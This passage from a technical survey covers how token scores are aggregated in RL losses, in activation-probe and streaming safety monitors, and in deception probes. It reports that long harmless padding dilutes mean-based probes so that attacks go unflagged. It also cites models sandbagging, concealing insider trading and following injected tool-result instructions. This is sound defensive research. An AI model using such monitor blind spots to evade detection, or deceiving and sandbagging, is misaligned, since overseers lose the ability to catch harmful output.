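In the example, the wrong answers average 2,500 tokens and the right ones 2,000, so the token average shortens the model's answers. The answer average lengthens them, because 1/n averages 0.000625 for the wrong answers and 0.0005 for the right ones. The 1,000-token wrong answer has a large 1/n, which raises the average for the wrong answers. If the 4,000-token answer were right and one of the 2,000-token answers were wrong, the token average would lengthen answers too.

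Verma's warning therefore applies when the longer answers are mostly right. Even then, whether this is a bias is debatable, because longer answers would earn more reward in the toy model. Liu and colleagues' concern applies when wrong answers vary widely in length, so that the short ones are penalized most per token. On reasoning problems, where wrong answers are usually longer, the token average should usually push length down.

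The answer average can also shorten outputs, as *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes for a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages. The answer average gave their tokens extra weight, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. A constant divisor removes the extra weight, but training would still favour short outputs as long as they earned higher rewards.

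A better argument against the token average applies to agents, whose transcripts can become very long through repeated searches and failed attempts. *EviRover* shows that a few long transcripts can dominate an update under this average. In a group of 16 where one transcript is ten times as long as each of the others, that transcript has 40% of the weight, and the effective number of transcripts falls from 16 to 5.4.

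### Length as a sign of reasoning or reward hacking

A rise in answer length during training is weak evidence of deeper reasoning, even when accuracy also rises. Showing that the added text makes answers more accurate would be more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues tested this for self-reflection, such as rechecking a step. They took questions on which R1-Zero had produced self-reflection at least once and sampled 100 of its answers to each. On nearly half of these questions, answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. DeepSeek's base model also produced self-reflection before any reinforcement learning, so finding it in R1-Zero doesn't show that the training created it.

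Long answers can be less accurate than short ones even when the extra reasoning is useful. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to choose among three amounts of reasoning for each problem. The longest mode was the least accurate, which they attribute to the model using it for harder problems. A fair test of whether length helps must therefore compare answers to the same question.

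Longer answers are also weak evidence of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. If the reward depends only on the final answer, extra text doesn't increase it. A developer who sees answers fill up with repetition might suspect a flaw in the program that checks them, when the cause is that averaging the loss over tokens barely penalizes each token of a long wrong answer. Changing the checker wouldn't fix that, though if the reward itself gives higher scores to longer answers, changing the averaging wouldn't be enough either.

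The averaging rule isn't the only possible cause in the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that long answers arise from reinforcement learning optimization more generally. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues found that a second phase of training on very few problems could shorten a model's reasoning considerably while maintaining or improving its accuracy.

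A developer can separate these explanations by training two models that differ only in the averaging rule and tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers to a fixed set of questions. If only the wrong answers lengthen, and only under the answer average, the loss is the likely cause. If right answers lengthen under both rules and accuracy rises, the extra text is more likely to be useful reasoning.

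## Activation monitors on long inputs

Reasoning models write answers of tens of thousands of tokens, but some models accept prompts of about a million. Developers who monitor these prompts with probes need an aggregation rule that works at every length. The two simplest rules are the mean, which tends to miss harmful requests in long prompts, and the maximum, which tends to flag long prompts that are harmless.

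### From token scores to one decision

A probe reuses the model's activations, so scoring every token takes almost no extra computation. If the sequence score is above the threshold, the monitor may block the text or pass it to a slower, more accurate classifier.

Several rules lie between the mean and the maximum. The *largest rolling mean* averages the scores in every run of w neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. An *exponential moving average* updates a running score e after each token,

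eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁,

and the monitor keeps its highest value. Recent tokens count most. If the token scores are independent, this smooths out noise about as well as a plain average of 2/α − 1 tokens, which is 3 tokens for α = 0.5 and 19 for α = 0.1.

*Softmax weighting* takes a weighted mean of all token scores, with weights proportional to exp(sₜ/φ). It approaches the maximum when the temperature φ is low and the mean when φ is high. *Attention weighting* also takes a weighted mean, but the weights come from a second learned score, so a token can count heavily without scoring high. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the word "jammer" has a high risk score, but the probe puts more weight on "research" and "purposes" and classifies the text as low-stakes.

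The table shows the rules applied to two invented texts in which most tokens score −2. One text has a single token that scores +4, such as an alarming word in a harmless sentence. The other has four consecutive tokens that each score +2, such as a harmful phrase.

| Rule | One high token, 20 tokens in all | Same, 2,000 tokens | Four-token phrase, 20 tokens in all | Same, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
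| Mean | −1.70 | −2.00 | −1.20 | −1.99 |
| Softmax weighting, φ = 1 | 3.73 | −0.99 | 1.73 | −1.61 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Largest mean of four tokens | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a threshold of zero, softmax weighting flags both short texts but neither long one. Only the rolling mean flags the phrase and ignores the single word. The last three rules give the same score at both lengths because the background scores never vary. If the background scores were noisy, these three rules would give higher scores to longer texts.

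### The Gemini study

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how such rules perform on very long prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples with no long prompts, and set the thresholds on short prompts. To make the long test prompts, they combined short prompts, some harmful and some harmless, with large amounts of public code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

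Some of the probes have several *heads*, each of which scores every token separately. The MultiMax probes take the highest score from each head and add these scores up. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
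|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.01% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 1.88% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax, default heads | 15.31% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 1.12% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
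| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The linear mean probe and the 20-head MultiMax probe make similar errors on short prompts. On long prompts, the mean probe misses almost every attack, while the MultiMax probe flags four out of five harmless prompts. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed either failure.

The two linear probes give the cleanest comparison of aggregation rules, because both were trained with the mean and differ only in how the monitor combines their token scores afterwards. Switching to the exponential moving average cut missed attacks from 99.13% to 1.73% but raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.55%.

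#### Dilution in the mean and attention probes

The dilution formula predicts the mean probe's failure. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score 6 points above the rest, they raise the mean by only 0.0007. When scores are noisy, that increase is too small for a lower threshold to help much.

Attention weighting can resist dilution, but only if the probe gives the relevant tokens enough weight. For 50 relevant tokens to carry half of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, each needs 19 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 900,000-token prompt, each needs 18,000 times as much. Because the weights are exponentials of the attention scores, the relevant tokens' scores must exceed the background by 9.8 instead of 2.9. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn such a large gap. Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe as prone to false alarms on long prompts,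 but in their results it flagged none of the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks.

Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the attention probe, so the aggregation rule alone didn't cause the failure. Training this way cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations of long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. The retrained probe's error rates don't work out to whole numbers of errors on the prompts used to test the other probes, so it may have been tested on a different sample.

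Dilution also affects guardrails, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (2026) measured how much attention six of them gave to an unsafe passage when classifying the input. As harmless text lengthened the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, that attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the added text repeated the unsafe passage instead, attention to unsafe text was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the harmless text caused the drop, not length itself. The drop was also far smaller than the 128-fold increase in length, so these models compensate for much of the dilution.

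#### Growing maxima and misplaced thresholds

The MultiMax probes avoid dilution, but the maximum score tends to rise with input length. For independent standard normal scores, the expected maximum is 3.24 over 1,000 tokens and about 4.85 over 900,000. MultiMax sums one maximum per head, so these increases add up across heads.

More heads may therefore make the problem worse, but chance could explain just as much of the jump from 7.76% to 82.14%. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest error on short validation prompts. Probes scored by MultiMax varied especially widely across these runs, so the 82.14% is better treated as one unlucky result than as typical of maximum-based rules.

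A higher threshold prevents many of these false alarms. The main results count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. When the researchers counted it 50 times as heavily, the probe trained with attention but evaluated with MultiMax flagged 3.82% of harmless long prompts instead of 43.97%, and missed 2.16% of attacks instead of none. The 20-head probe's false alarms fell from 82.14% to 23.40%, and it missed 0.87% of attacks. Some of the improvement may come from selecting a different training run. The linear mean probe missed every long attack under this weighting. Taking a maximum can therefore preserve a usable signal even when the threshold is badly placed, while averaging over the whole prompt may remove almost all of it.

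Using different rules for training and scoring can also cause errors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes to the last token of each text, then scored every token and took the maximum. AUROC was lower than with the last token alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. But a mismatch isn't always harmful. When the Gemini researchers scored a rolling-window probe with MultiMax, it missed 1.73% of long attacks and flagged 1.85% of harmless long prompts.

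#### Why a window helps

A rolling window limits dilution because a harmful passage is averaged with at most a few neighbouring tokens, however long the prompt is. It also slows the growth of the maximum score as prompts get longer. Averaging ten independent scores divides their standard deviation by about 3.2, so the expected rise in the maximum between 1,000 and 900,000 tokens shrinks from 1.6 to roughly 0.5. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because neighbouring scores are correlated and the attention weights within the window can concentrate on one token.

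The linear probe with the exponential moving average had many more false alarms than the rolling-window probe, possibly because α = 0.5 smooths over only about three tokens. But the rolling-window probe also passes activations through a small neural network first, so the way the probes combine token scores may not explain the whole difference.

The rolling-window probe isn't clearly better than the other successful probes. For the probes trained on short prompts, the miss rates on long attacks all fit a test set of 231 attacks, which would make 3.03% seven misses and 1.73% four. Kramár and colleagues found no significant difference in overall error between their top probes. When asked to classify the prompts itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of long attacks and flagged 0.7% of harmless long prompts, at more than 10,000 times the cost of a probe.

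### Deciding while the model writes

A monitor that checks prompts can read the whole text before deciding. A monitor that checks a response while the model is writing it has to decide repeatedly, because harmful text could otherwise reach the user before the response ends. If Sₜ is the score after t tokens, the monitor flags the response as soon as any Sₜ exceeds the threshold. This is the same as flagging it when

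max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ) > threshold.

A streaming monitor flags a response as soon as Sₜ, the score after t tokens, exceeds the threshold. It therefore applies a running maximum, even if each Sₜ is an average. Suppose the token scores are 1, −3, −3 and −3, and the threshold is zero. The mean of the full response is −2, but the running mean starts at 1, so the monitor flags the response after one token. Early averages vary the most because they cover few tokens, so the opening of a response can cause a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

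Evaluations of streaming monitors should account for this. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks responses sentence by sentence, counts a safe response as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any point. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) scores finished responses by their highest token score, so its response-level results reflect what a streaming monitor would do.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates for Kelp, a detector that reads a model's activations as the model writes. Across three models and two datasets, the rate averaged 5.0% on completed responses and 8.9% during streaming, and it was higher during streaming for every pair of model and dataset. The two rates may come from different outputs of the detector, so the running maximum may not explain the whole gap. On one of the datasets, both Kelp and the paper's own detector, TRACE, made most of their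 false positives on the longest fifth of safe responses.

TRACE estimates a risk qₜ between 0 and 1 for each token and combines them as

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

This score can never fall, so its final value is also its maximum. It behaves like a sum of non-negative scores, because −log(1 − Rₜ) is the sum of −log(1 − qₜ) over the tokens. With a constant risk of 0.001 per token, the score would cross the threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens. Training can counteract this accumulation by pushing the risks in safe responses close to zero, and TRACE had fewer streaming false positives than Kelp in five of the six settings. Responses much longer than those in training would be a harder test.

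Another option is to require more than one high score. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares a detector called ToRA, which flags a response at the first token above the threshold, with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which needs two unsafe tokens in a row. The second rule amounts to taking the lower score in each pair of neighbouring tokens and then the maximum over all pairs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the two detectors caught similar shares of unsafe responses (83.6% and 84.7%), but ToRA's median delay was 5 tokens and Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 7. At a 1% false alarm rate, the delays were 8.3 and 17 tokens. According to the paper, the different decision rules may explain part of this gap.

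The same problem arises when one task gives a monitor several chances to raise an alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false alarm rate per chance becomes 40.1% over ten independent chances. In one of Gao's tests, an AI agent had read a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and the monitor had to predict in which of ten attempts the agent would follow it. A monitor that used mean activations had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once. The sample is small, and agents don't normally make ten attempts at a task, but the result shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful detection under a strict limit on false alarms.

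### Training probes for streaming

A streaming probe scores every part of an exchange, but its training labels usually apply to the whole exchange. If a harmful exchange starts harmlessly, ordinary training penalizes the probe for giving the opening a low score.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, address this in Anthropic's monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In training, they average the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, so that one high-scoring token can't easily produce a false alarm. They weight each window's loss in proportion to exp(window score/φ), with φ = 1, so the highest-scoring windows get most of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score without much penalty. When the whole exchange is harmless, the loss comes mostly from the windows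 closest to causing a false alarm, which matches how the monitor works in use, where one false alarm blocks the rest of the response.

In use, the monitor replaces the rolling mean with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. The softmax weights apply only to the training loss, so they don't dilute the monitor's score after training. They could still cause problems when training on very long texts. If five harmful windows score 3 and the harmless ones score −4, the harmless windows have 1.8% of the total weight when there are 100 of them, but 65% when there are 10,000.

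Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attack exchanges collected from human testers, using a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats. Window averaging and the weighted loss each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most, to about 1.4%. The exchanges had at most 20,000 tokens, so the test didn't cover prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

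In a trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system would have refused 0.05%. This second stage makes the false alarms of a maximum-based rule much easier to accept, because most of them trigger extra computation but never affect a user.

#### Averaging the highest windows

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (April 2026) argues that softmax weighting and taking the maximum both rely too much on a few technical terms. Its method keeps the 16-token windows but trains on the average of the eight highest window scores. For harmless exchanges, it also penalizes large differences between suspicious windows.

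The paper reports a 35.55% higher true positive rate than strong streaming baselines at a false positive rate of 1%. This is probably a gain in percentage points over the Anthropic-style probe on Llama-3.1-8B, because the paper also reports a 16.80% gain, which is the difference between the full method's 82.15% and that probe's 65.35%. Both scores are averages over two biology test sets, measured by a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates. Most of the 16.80-point gain came from the new rule, which scored 78.83% without the penalty.

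The new method's benefit depends heavily on the harmless texts in the test. When these were ordinary chats, the new method scored 96.00% and a rolling-window probe like the one from the Gemini study scored 93.41%. On biology conversations, some harmful and some harmless, the new method scored 68.29% and the rolling-window probe scored 19.58%. A developer who checked for false alarms only on everyday chats would see little reason to prefer either method.

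The paper attributes the gain to requiring several windows to support a harmful prediction. But the windows overlap, so a single high-scoring token appears in 16 of them and can raise all eight top scores. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from separate parts of the text. Some of the gain may instead come from computing one loss per exchange, whereas the Anthropic method computes one per window.

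More smoothing (a lower α) also helped when the probes were in use. Performance was best with α = 0.1 and fell steadily as α rose to 0.7, for both the new method and the Anthropic-style probe. This suggests that the Gemini study's α = 0.5 may have been a poor setting for its linear probe.

### Where averages do better

McKenzie and colleagues reached a different ranking. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or financial advice, and tested them on six datasets with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Attention weighting, softmax weighting and the mean had the highest AUROC. The maximum and the largest mean over any 40-token window came close only on a set of medical dialogues.

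Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. The word "emergency" can describe a heart attack or a door, and their probe wrongly rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency door as high-stakes. By contrast, a request for help with a cyberattack can be harmful whatever surrounds it. The texts were also short enough for an average to retain a useful signal. Softmax weighting did well partly because its temperature of 5 made it close to a mean. A token that scored 6 points above another got only 3.3 times its weight, compared with about 400 times at a temperature of 1.

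These rankings are based on AUROC. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend using it as a first filter, not as the only monitor.

The Gemini researchers found something similar when they tested their probes with the open model Gemma-2 9B on public datasets covering topics such as ethics and news. The training and test texts came from the same sources, and attention probes did slightly better with their usual weighted average than with maxima.

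## Deception probes and the choice of tokens to average

A response can mislead throughout or be accurate except for one false word, so developers who use probes to detect deception have to decide which tokens count towards a response's score. They usually average over nearly all the tokens.

### The standard design

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested a design that later studies often reuse. One of its two training sets consists of short factual statements. Each statement appears twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from a single token's activations which instruction the model received.

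Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a statement beginning "The blue whale is the" could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe therefore has to learn the effect of the instruction, not whether the statement is true. In use, the probe scores each token of a new response, and the monitor compares the mean score with a threshold.

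Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied such probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence.

Averaging is one weakness. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe suffered from "aggregation errors" and sometimes flagged completely honest responses. The mean can be misleading even when every token score is reasonable. Suppose a 40-token response contains a six-token lie that scores 3 on each token, and the other tokens score −1. The mean is −0.4. An honest answer to a question about fraud might score 0.2 on every token, which would make it look more deceptive than the response containing the lie.

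Averaging doesn't explain all the failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had the same Llama model answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The probe trained on contrasting instructions had an AUROC of 0.862. When both the true and the false answers followed the same character prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.438, even though the probe and its token-selection rule were unchanged. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute such failures largely to training data in which honesty coincides with something else, such as following instructions.

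### The whole response or its last four tokens

An experiment from September 2026 tested whether averaging makes a deception probe sensitive to a response's format. Its author had earlier trained probes on role-playing responses and tested them on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. The AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 on five models, so the probes usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. The role-playing responses were free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses were structured answers to multiple-choice questions. Averaging over the whole response might have made the scores reflect that difference in format.

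Each of 912 sandbagging responses was replaced with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the selected answer. One probe used the average activations of the whole response, and another used only the last four tokens. The table gives their AUROCs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was not used in deciding on four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
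|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Correcting an error in how the code split some training responses changed the difference to 0.395.

An AUROC of 0.221 means the probe separated the two groups fairly well but in the wrong direction, and reversing its output would give 0.779. The rise to 0.428 with the template is not an improvement, because it brings the result close to chance. The rewriting therefore removed most of the information the whole-response probe had been using, as one would expect if that information came from the format or the reasoning rather than the selected answer.

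The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, because the template removed the reasoning along with the format. The reasoning was also the basis for labelling a response as sandbagging, so it is unclear whether the short replacement sentence is deceptive. Removing only the formatting tags had made little difference in earlier tests. The only template tested always puts the answer near the end, which is the part of the response the four-token rule uses.

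Each rule also had its own probe, trained on 287 role-playing examples, so the results compare two combinations of probe and rule. One researcher carried out the confirmation, on one small Llama model. In an exploratory test on Gemma-2-9B, the template had almost no effect on the whole-response result. The dataset a question came from was enough by itself to predict the labels with an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each dataset, but one dataset had only 21 deceptive examples and another had only 29 honest ones.

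### Why token choice mattered little in 2,000 other probes

Natarajan and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the choice of tokens explained 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 71.0% and 0.3%.

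Both findings can be right, because the larger study compared much more similar options. Its five choices were the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and only the markers that structure the chat. Its training responses were single facts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used similar data, and a median of six tokens remained after it cut the last five words. At that length, "the first five" and "all but the last five" are almost the same tokens. The two responses in each training pair also had identical wording, unlike the honest and deceptive replies in the role-playing data, so the probe couldn't learn to associate a format with deception.

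A factor can also have large effects but explain little of the variance if those effects point in opposite directions. In the four results of the template experiment, the template changed the AUROC by about 0.2 under each rule, but in opposite directions, so the template alone explains 0.1% of the variance. The choice of tokens explains 38%, and the interaction between the two explains the remaining 62%. In the study by Natarajan and colleagues, 23.6% of the variance on Gemma was unexplained, and some of it could come from token choices that help with one kind of response and hurt with another.

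The study is still good evidence that a developer should look at the training data first. Under the same token rule, the best of 16 specialized instruction pairs raised the AUROC on one set of lies told under pressure from 0.374 to 0.697, though Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the results. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly compared two probes that read only the marker at the end of the response. In the test with a shared character prompt, one scored 0.885, and the other scored 0.976 after training on a wider range of examples, including some where the model had been told to answer incorrectly.

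Larger changes in token choice have larger effects. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on unfamiliar scenarios. Logistic regression scored 0.722 with the mean over the response but only 0.571 with the last token. However, the second-best probe, at 0.696, used the last token and the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activations. The better choice of tokens therefore depended on the fitting method.

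The best choice of tokens also depended on where the relevant words were. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the same study found that last-token probes did best. The replies shared a template and differed mainly in their final words, so averaging diluted the difference. EleutherAI likewise found that the mean did better on one collection of classification datasets and the last token did better on another.

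The mean may work better when the test data are unfamiliar. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Averaging over the response and reading its last token worked about equally well on familiar data, but averaging worked better on data further from the training set. A randomly chosen response token was about as robust as the last one, so the average may have been more robust because it combined many tokens.

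### A poor rule or a mismatch

When an aggregation rule gives poor results, the rule may be unsuitable for the task, or the probe may have been trained for a different rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows why this distinction matters. It scored its last-token probes by the maximum, as described earlier, but refitted the probe's weights, or direction, to averaged activations before testing the mean. The table gives the change in AUROC from the last-token result.

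| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum, same direction | Mean, refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

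All six losses with the maximum are statistically significant. With the mean, only the losses on truthfulness for Llama and Gemma are.

Only the mean had a direction fitted for it, so the results don't show that the maximum is a much worse rule. Training a probe on last tokens doesn't stop it from giving high scores to features that occur only in the middle of a text. If a person's name happens to score highly, the maximum will select it in both true and false answers. The paper concludes only that a last-token direction doesn't transfer to scoring every token. A direction fitted to averaged activations did no better than the last token when combined with the maximum, but that is also a mismatch. No version used a direction fitted to tokens from every position.

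A detector trained with the maximum can outperform one trained with the mean. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested this on *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. Its detector learns a set of features for each token and keeps the highest value of each feature across the response. It beat an otherwise similar detector that averaged the features, and did so in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points in AUROC on four question-answering benchmarks. This shows that the maximum isn't inherently a poor rule, but not that it's the right one for deception, which differs from hallucination.

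The standard deception probe also has a mild mismatch, because it is trained on individual tokens but scores each response by the mean of its token scores. This matters little when every training response has about six tokens. If training responses vary in length, a 300-token response supplies ten times as many training examples as a 30-token one, although each response counts once when the probe is tested.

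The mismatch can be greater for nonlinear probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trains probes on single tokens and then applies them to the average activations of the response. For a linear probe, this gives the same score as averaging the token scores, but one of the paper's probes also uses products of activations. If such a probe squared one activation, and two tokens had values of −1 and 3, the average activation would be 1 and would score 1, while the token scores would be 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The product-based probe had a lower average AUROC than logistic regression (0.42 against 0.47), but no test shows whether the mismatch contributed.

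A developer can separate the two explanations by training a probe for each rule and scoring each probe with every rule. If the maximum does badly only with probes trained for another rule, the cause is the mismatch between the training and scoring rules.

### Labels for individual tokens

Developers can label only the tokens that contain the falsehood as deceptive, rather than the whole response, and train the probe to give high scores only to those tokens. The probe is then less likely to react to format, and a reviewer can see which passage caused an alarm.

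Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for invented names, dates and citations. They chose these items because each has clear boundaries in the text and a web search can check it. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the items in long answers, searched for evidence and labelled each one as supported or not. Items without enough evidence counted as hallucinated.

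Even a marked item can contain more text than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

(1 − ω) × (loss over tokens) + ω × (loss over the highest score in each item).

The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learned from every token and later had to give a high score to only one token in each false item. The probe was also tested on the maximum token score in each item, so training and scoring matched. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 for individual items in long answers, compared with 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty.

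The labels were costly and imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If the false flags were independent, an accurate answer with ten items would have an 82% chance of containing at least one. Even with token labels, a monitor that judges whole responses needs a rule for combining the scores of different passages.

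Token labels may improve judgments of whole answers. In a small test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a probe trained on 114 factual statements with token labels classified whole statements better than one trained on the average activations of more than 600 statements. But the two probes were tested on different questions, and the token-level probe didn't transfer reliably to other formats.

Deception is harder to label than factual error, because a lie depends on what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked models a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the resulting labels, about 25% changed. Those labels covered whole responses. Token labels would also have to identify the exact words that contradict the model's belief, and some deception has no such words,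 because a model can mislead a user by leaving out an important fact even if every token it writes is true.

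## How to audit an aggregation rule

A developer who has saved the token scores can check, without running the model again, how much a conclusion depends on the aggregation rule. Some other checks require rescoring edited texts. The eight steps here apply to log-probabilities, log-ratios, step rewards and probe outputs.

This section uses an invented example throughout. A developer tests whether a language model assigns higher probability to true answers than to false ones. Each of 200 questions comes with one true and one false answer, and the model passes a question if the true answer has the higher summed log-probability. It passes 124 questions, or 62%.

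### 1. Save the token scores

Nobody can recover token scores from a published sum or mean, so the developer has to save them when the model runs. They take little space, since 400 answers of 50 tokens each need only 80 kilobytes at four bytes per score. The developer should also save each token's text and note whether the scores cover the end symbol or any part of the prompt.

Adding up the saved scores should reproduce the 62%. If the result is 58%, the evaluation code may be cutting off long answers or counting the last token of the prompt. The audit also needs saved scores for the edited texts, which Zheng's public records of the main deletion test lack.

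### 2. Recompute the result under other rules

The developer changes only the aggregation rule and keeps the questions, the model and the token scores fixed. If anything else changes too, a reversal in the results is hard to interpret. For example, two setups from Qian and colleagues ranked six models in largely opposite orders, but the setups differed in four ways besides normalization.

The table splits the invented results by which answer is longer. The last column is for a predictor that always picks the shorter answer and gets half credit for ties.

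| Pairs | Number | Sum passes | Mean passes | Shorter answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer shorter | 100 | 88 | 54 | 100 |
| Equal length | 40 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| True answer longer | 60 | 12 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 124 (62%) | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) |

The sum and the mean disagree on 64 of the 200 questions, although their totals are nearly equal. Log-probabilities are negative, so the sum favors shorter answers more than the mean does. All 34 disagreements where the true answer is shorter are questions that the sum passes and the mean fails, and all 30 where it is longer go the other way. It is a bad result if switching rules changes the conclusion, but also if the conclusion stays the same and hides this many reversals. The two rules must agree on pairs of equal length, so any difference there means a bug.

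### 3. Compare with a predictor that sees only length

Always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of the questions right, so the sum's score of 62% is very weak evidence that the model can recognize true answers. In the 160 pairs of unequal length, the sum picks the shorter answer 136 times. The mean picks it only 72 times, so a preference for short answers can't explain the mean's score of 60%.

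*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that a baseline using only response length often matched or outperformed more elaborate methods of detecting hallucinations. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests AI interpretations of chest X-rays, a model given only the length of a response predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding three other features, including confidence, raised it to only 0.858.

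The length-only predictor should be able to fit a curve, because hallucination rates don't always rise steadily with length. The rates in *HalluCXR* were 59%, 35%, 75%, 93% and 97% from the shortest fifth of responses to the longest. The first figure is high because one model produced short outputs that were often wrong, so it also helps to fit the predictor separately for each model.

Response length alone can be a strong predictor even when the score doesn't rely on length, so the developer should also measure how the score itself changes with length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one dataset, one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, but the uncertainty scores didn't depend consistently on length. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) measures the relationship between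 score and length among correct answers only, so that a link between length and correctness can't produce the correlation.

### 4. Report results by length and on matched pairs

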